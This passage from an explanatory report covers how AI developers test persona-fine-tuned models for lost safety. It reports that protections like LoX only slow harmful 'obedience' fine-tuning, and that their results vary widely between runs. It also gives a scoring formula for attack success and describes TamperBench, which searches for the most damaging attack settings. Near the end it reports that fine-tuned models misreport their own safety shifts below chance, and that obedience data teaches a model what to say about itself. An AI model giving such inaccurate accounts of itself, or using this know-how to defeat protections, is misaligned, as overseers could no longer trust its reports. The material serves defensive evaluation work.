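*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports that its method slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Longer or more forceful training still made the protected models more harmful. Delay is useful if it makes an attack require a lot of compute, but the obedience attack requires so little that a determined attacker could run many times the usual amount of training.

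One of these methods, *LoX* (2025), has been tested on persona data. It identifies the main directions in which safety training changed a model's weights and moves the weights further along them before release. After persona training, Llama 2 7B had an average attack success rate of 42.3% with this protection and 84.3% without it. But the three protected runs varied widely, at 12%, 38% and 77%. Their standard deviation was 32.7 points, compared with the 11.6 points that Hu and colleagues found for their unprotected mixture. Adding safety examples during fine-tuning worked better in the same comparison, with attack success rates of 23%, 10% and 9%.

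The strength of the protection also mattered. At half strength, the protected model's rate was 97.6%, worse than with no protection. An unprotected Mistral model in the same study had rates of 68%, 0% and 42% in three runs, so the second run alone could have wrongly suggested that persona data did not affect Mistral.

### Testing the finished model

Because these protections are unreliable, a company needs to test the exact model it will release. Even if one model passes, another trained on the same file may fail.

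The test should use the persona's system prompt, a neutral one, and any other prompt the company plans to use later. Each prompt needs a full set of requests, because a model that complies with 1% of harmful requests has a 74% chance of refusing all 30 in a sample of 30.

Tests should also include harmless requests. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) reports that models given a persona in the prompt followed more harmful requests than the same models without one, and also refused more harmless ones. As conversations went on, the models with personas refused harmful requests more often, moving towards the usual level. In conversations about the persona itself, they also refused more and more harmless requests. Testing only first answers would miss these changes.

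The answers should get two separate scores, for whether the model complied and for whether the result was coherent. If *R* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and *c* is the share of its other answers that coherently do what the user asked, the attack success rate is

$$A = (1 - R)\,c$$

Two models that each refuse 40% of harmful requests can have very different attack success rates. If *c*, the share of unrefused requests that get a harmful answer, is 0.9 for one model and 0.1 for the other, the rates are 54% and 6%. The second model isn't safer in any sense its developer would want, because it merely fails to answer properly when it doesn't refuse. Its refusals would be just as weak after further training repaired its abilities. Zhong and Li separated these outcomes when they steered Llama towards compliance, and found that more than half of the answers were neither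 refusals nor harmful. Scoring the model on harmless tasks as well shows whether it has become incoherent in general.

*TamperBench* (2026) provides open-source tools for much of this work. They score safety and general usefulness separately, on models with or without a protection, and can search for the attack settings that do the most damage. The search is useful to developers who want to know how well a model will withstand attacks after release. A company with a finished persona model mainly needs the scoring.

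Asking a fine-tuned model whether it has become less safe would take less work than testing it. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tried this with 213 fine-tuned models that other people had published. They measured how each model's answers to 1,523 harmful requests differed from those of the model it was fine-tuned from. Then they asked the fine-tuned model whether it had become safer, riskier or neither in areas such as fraud and weapons.

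When asked directly, models based on Qwen3 14B answered correctly 12.9% of the time and models based on Gemma 3 12B 29.4%, both below the 33.3% expected from random guessing. The researchers also trained an add-on to report such changes, using the internal difference that fine-tuning had made. With it, accuracy on new models in familiar areas rose to 72.6% and 60.6%, compared with 64.6% and 53.7% for always giving the most common answer.

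When both the models and the areas were new, the add-on scored 56.3% and 51.9%, compared with 48.4% and 51.0% for always giving the most common answer. A simple classifier using the models' activations did about as well overall, and better when only the areas were new. An obedience-trained model poses a further difficulty because its data teaches it what to say about itself. A provider with thousands of fine-tuned models could use the add-on to decide which to examine first, but would still have to send them harmful requests to find out whether they refuse.
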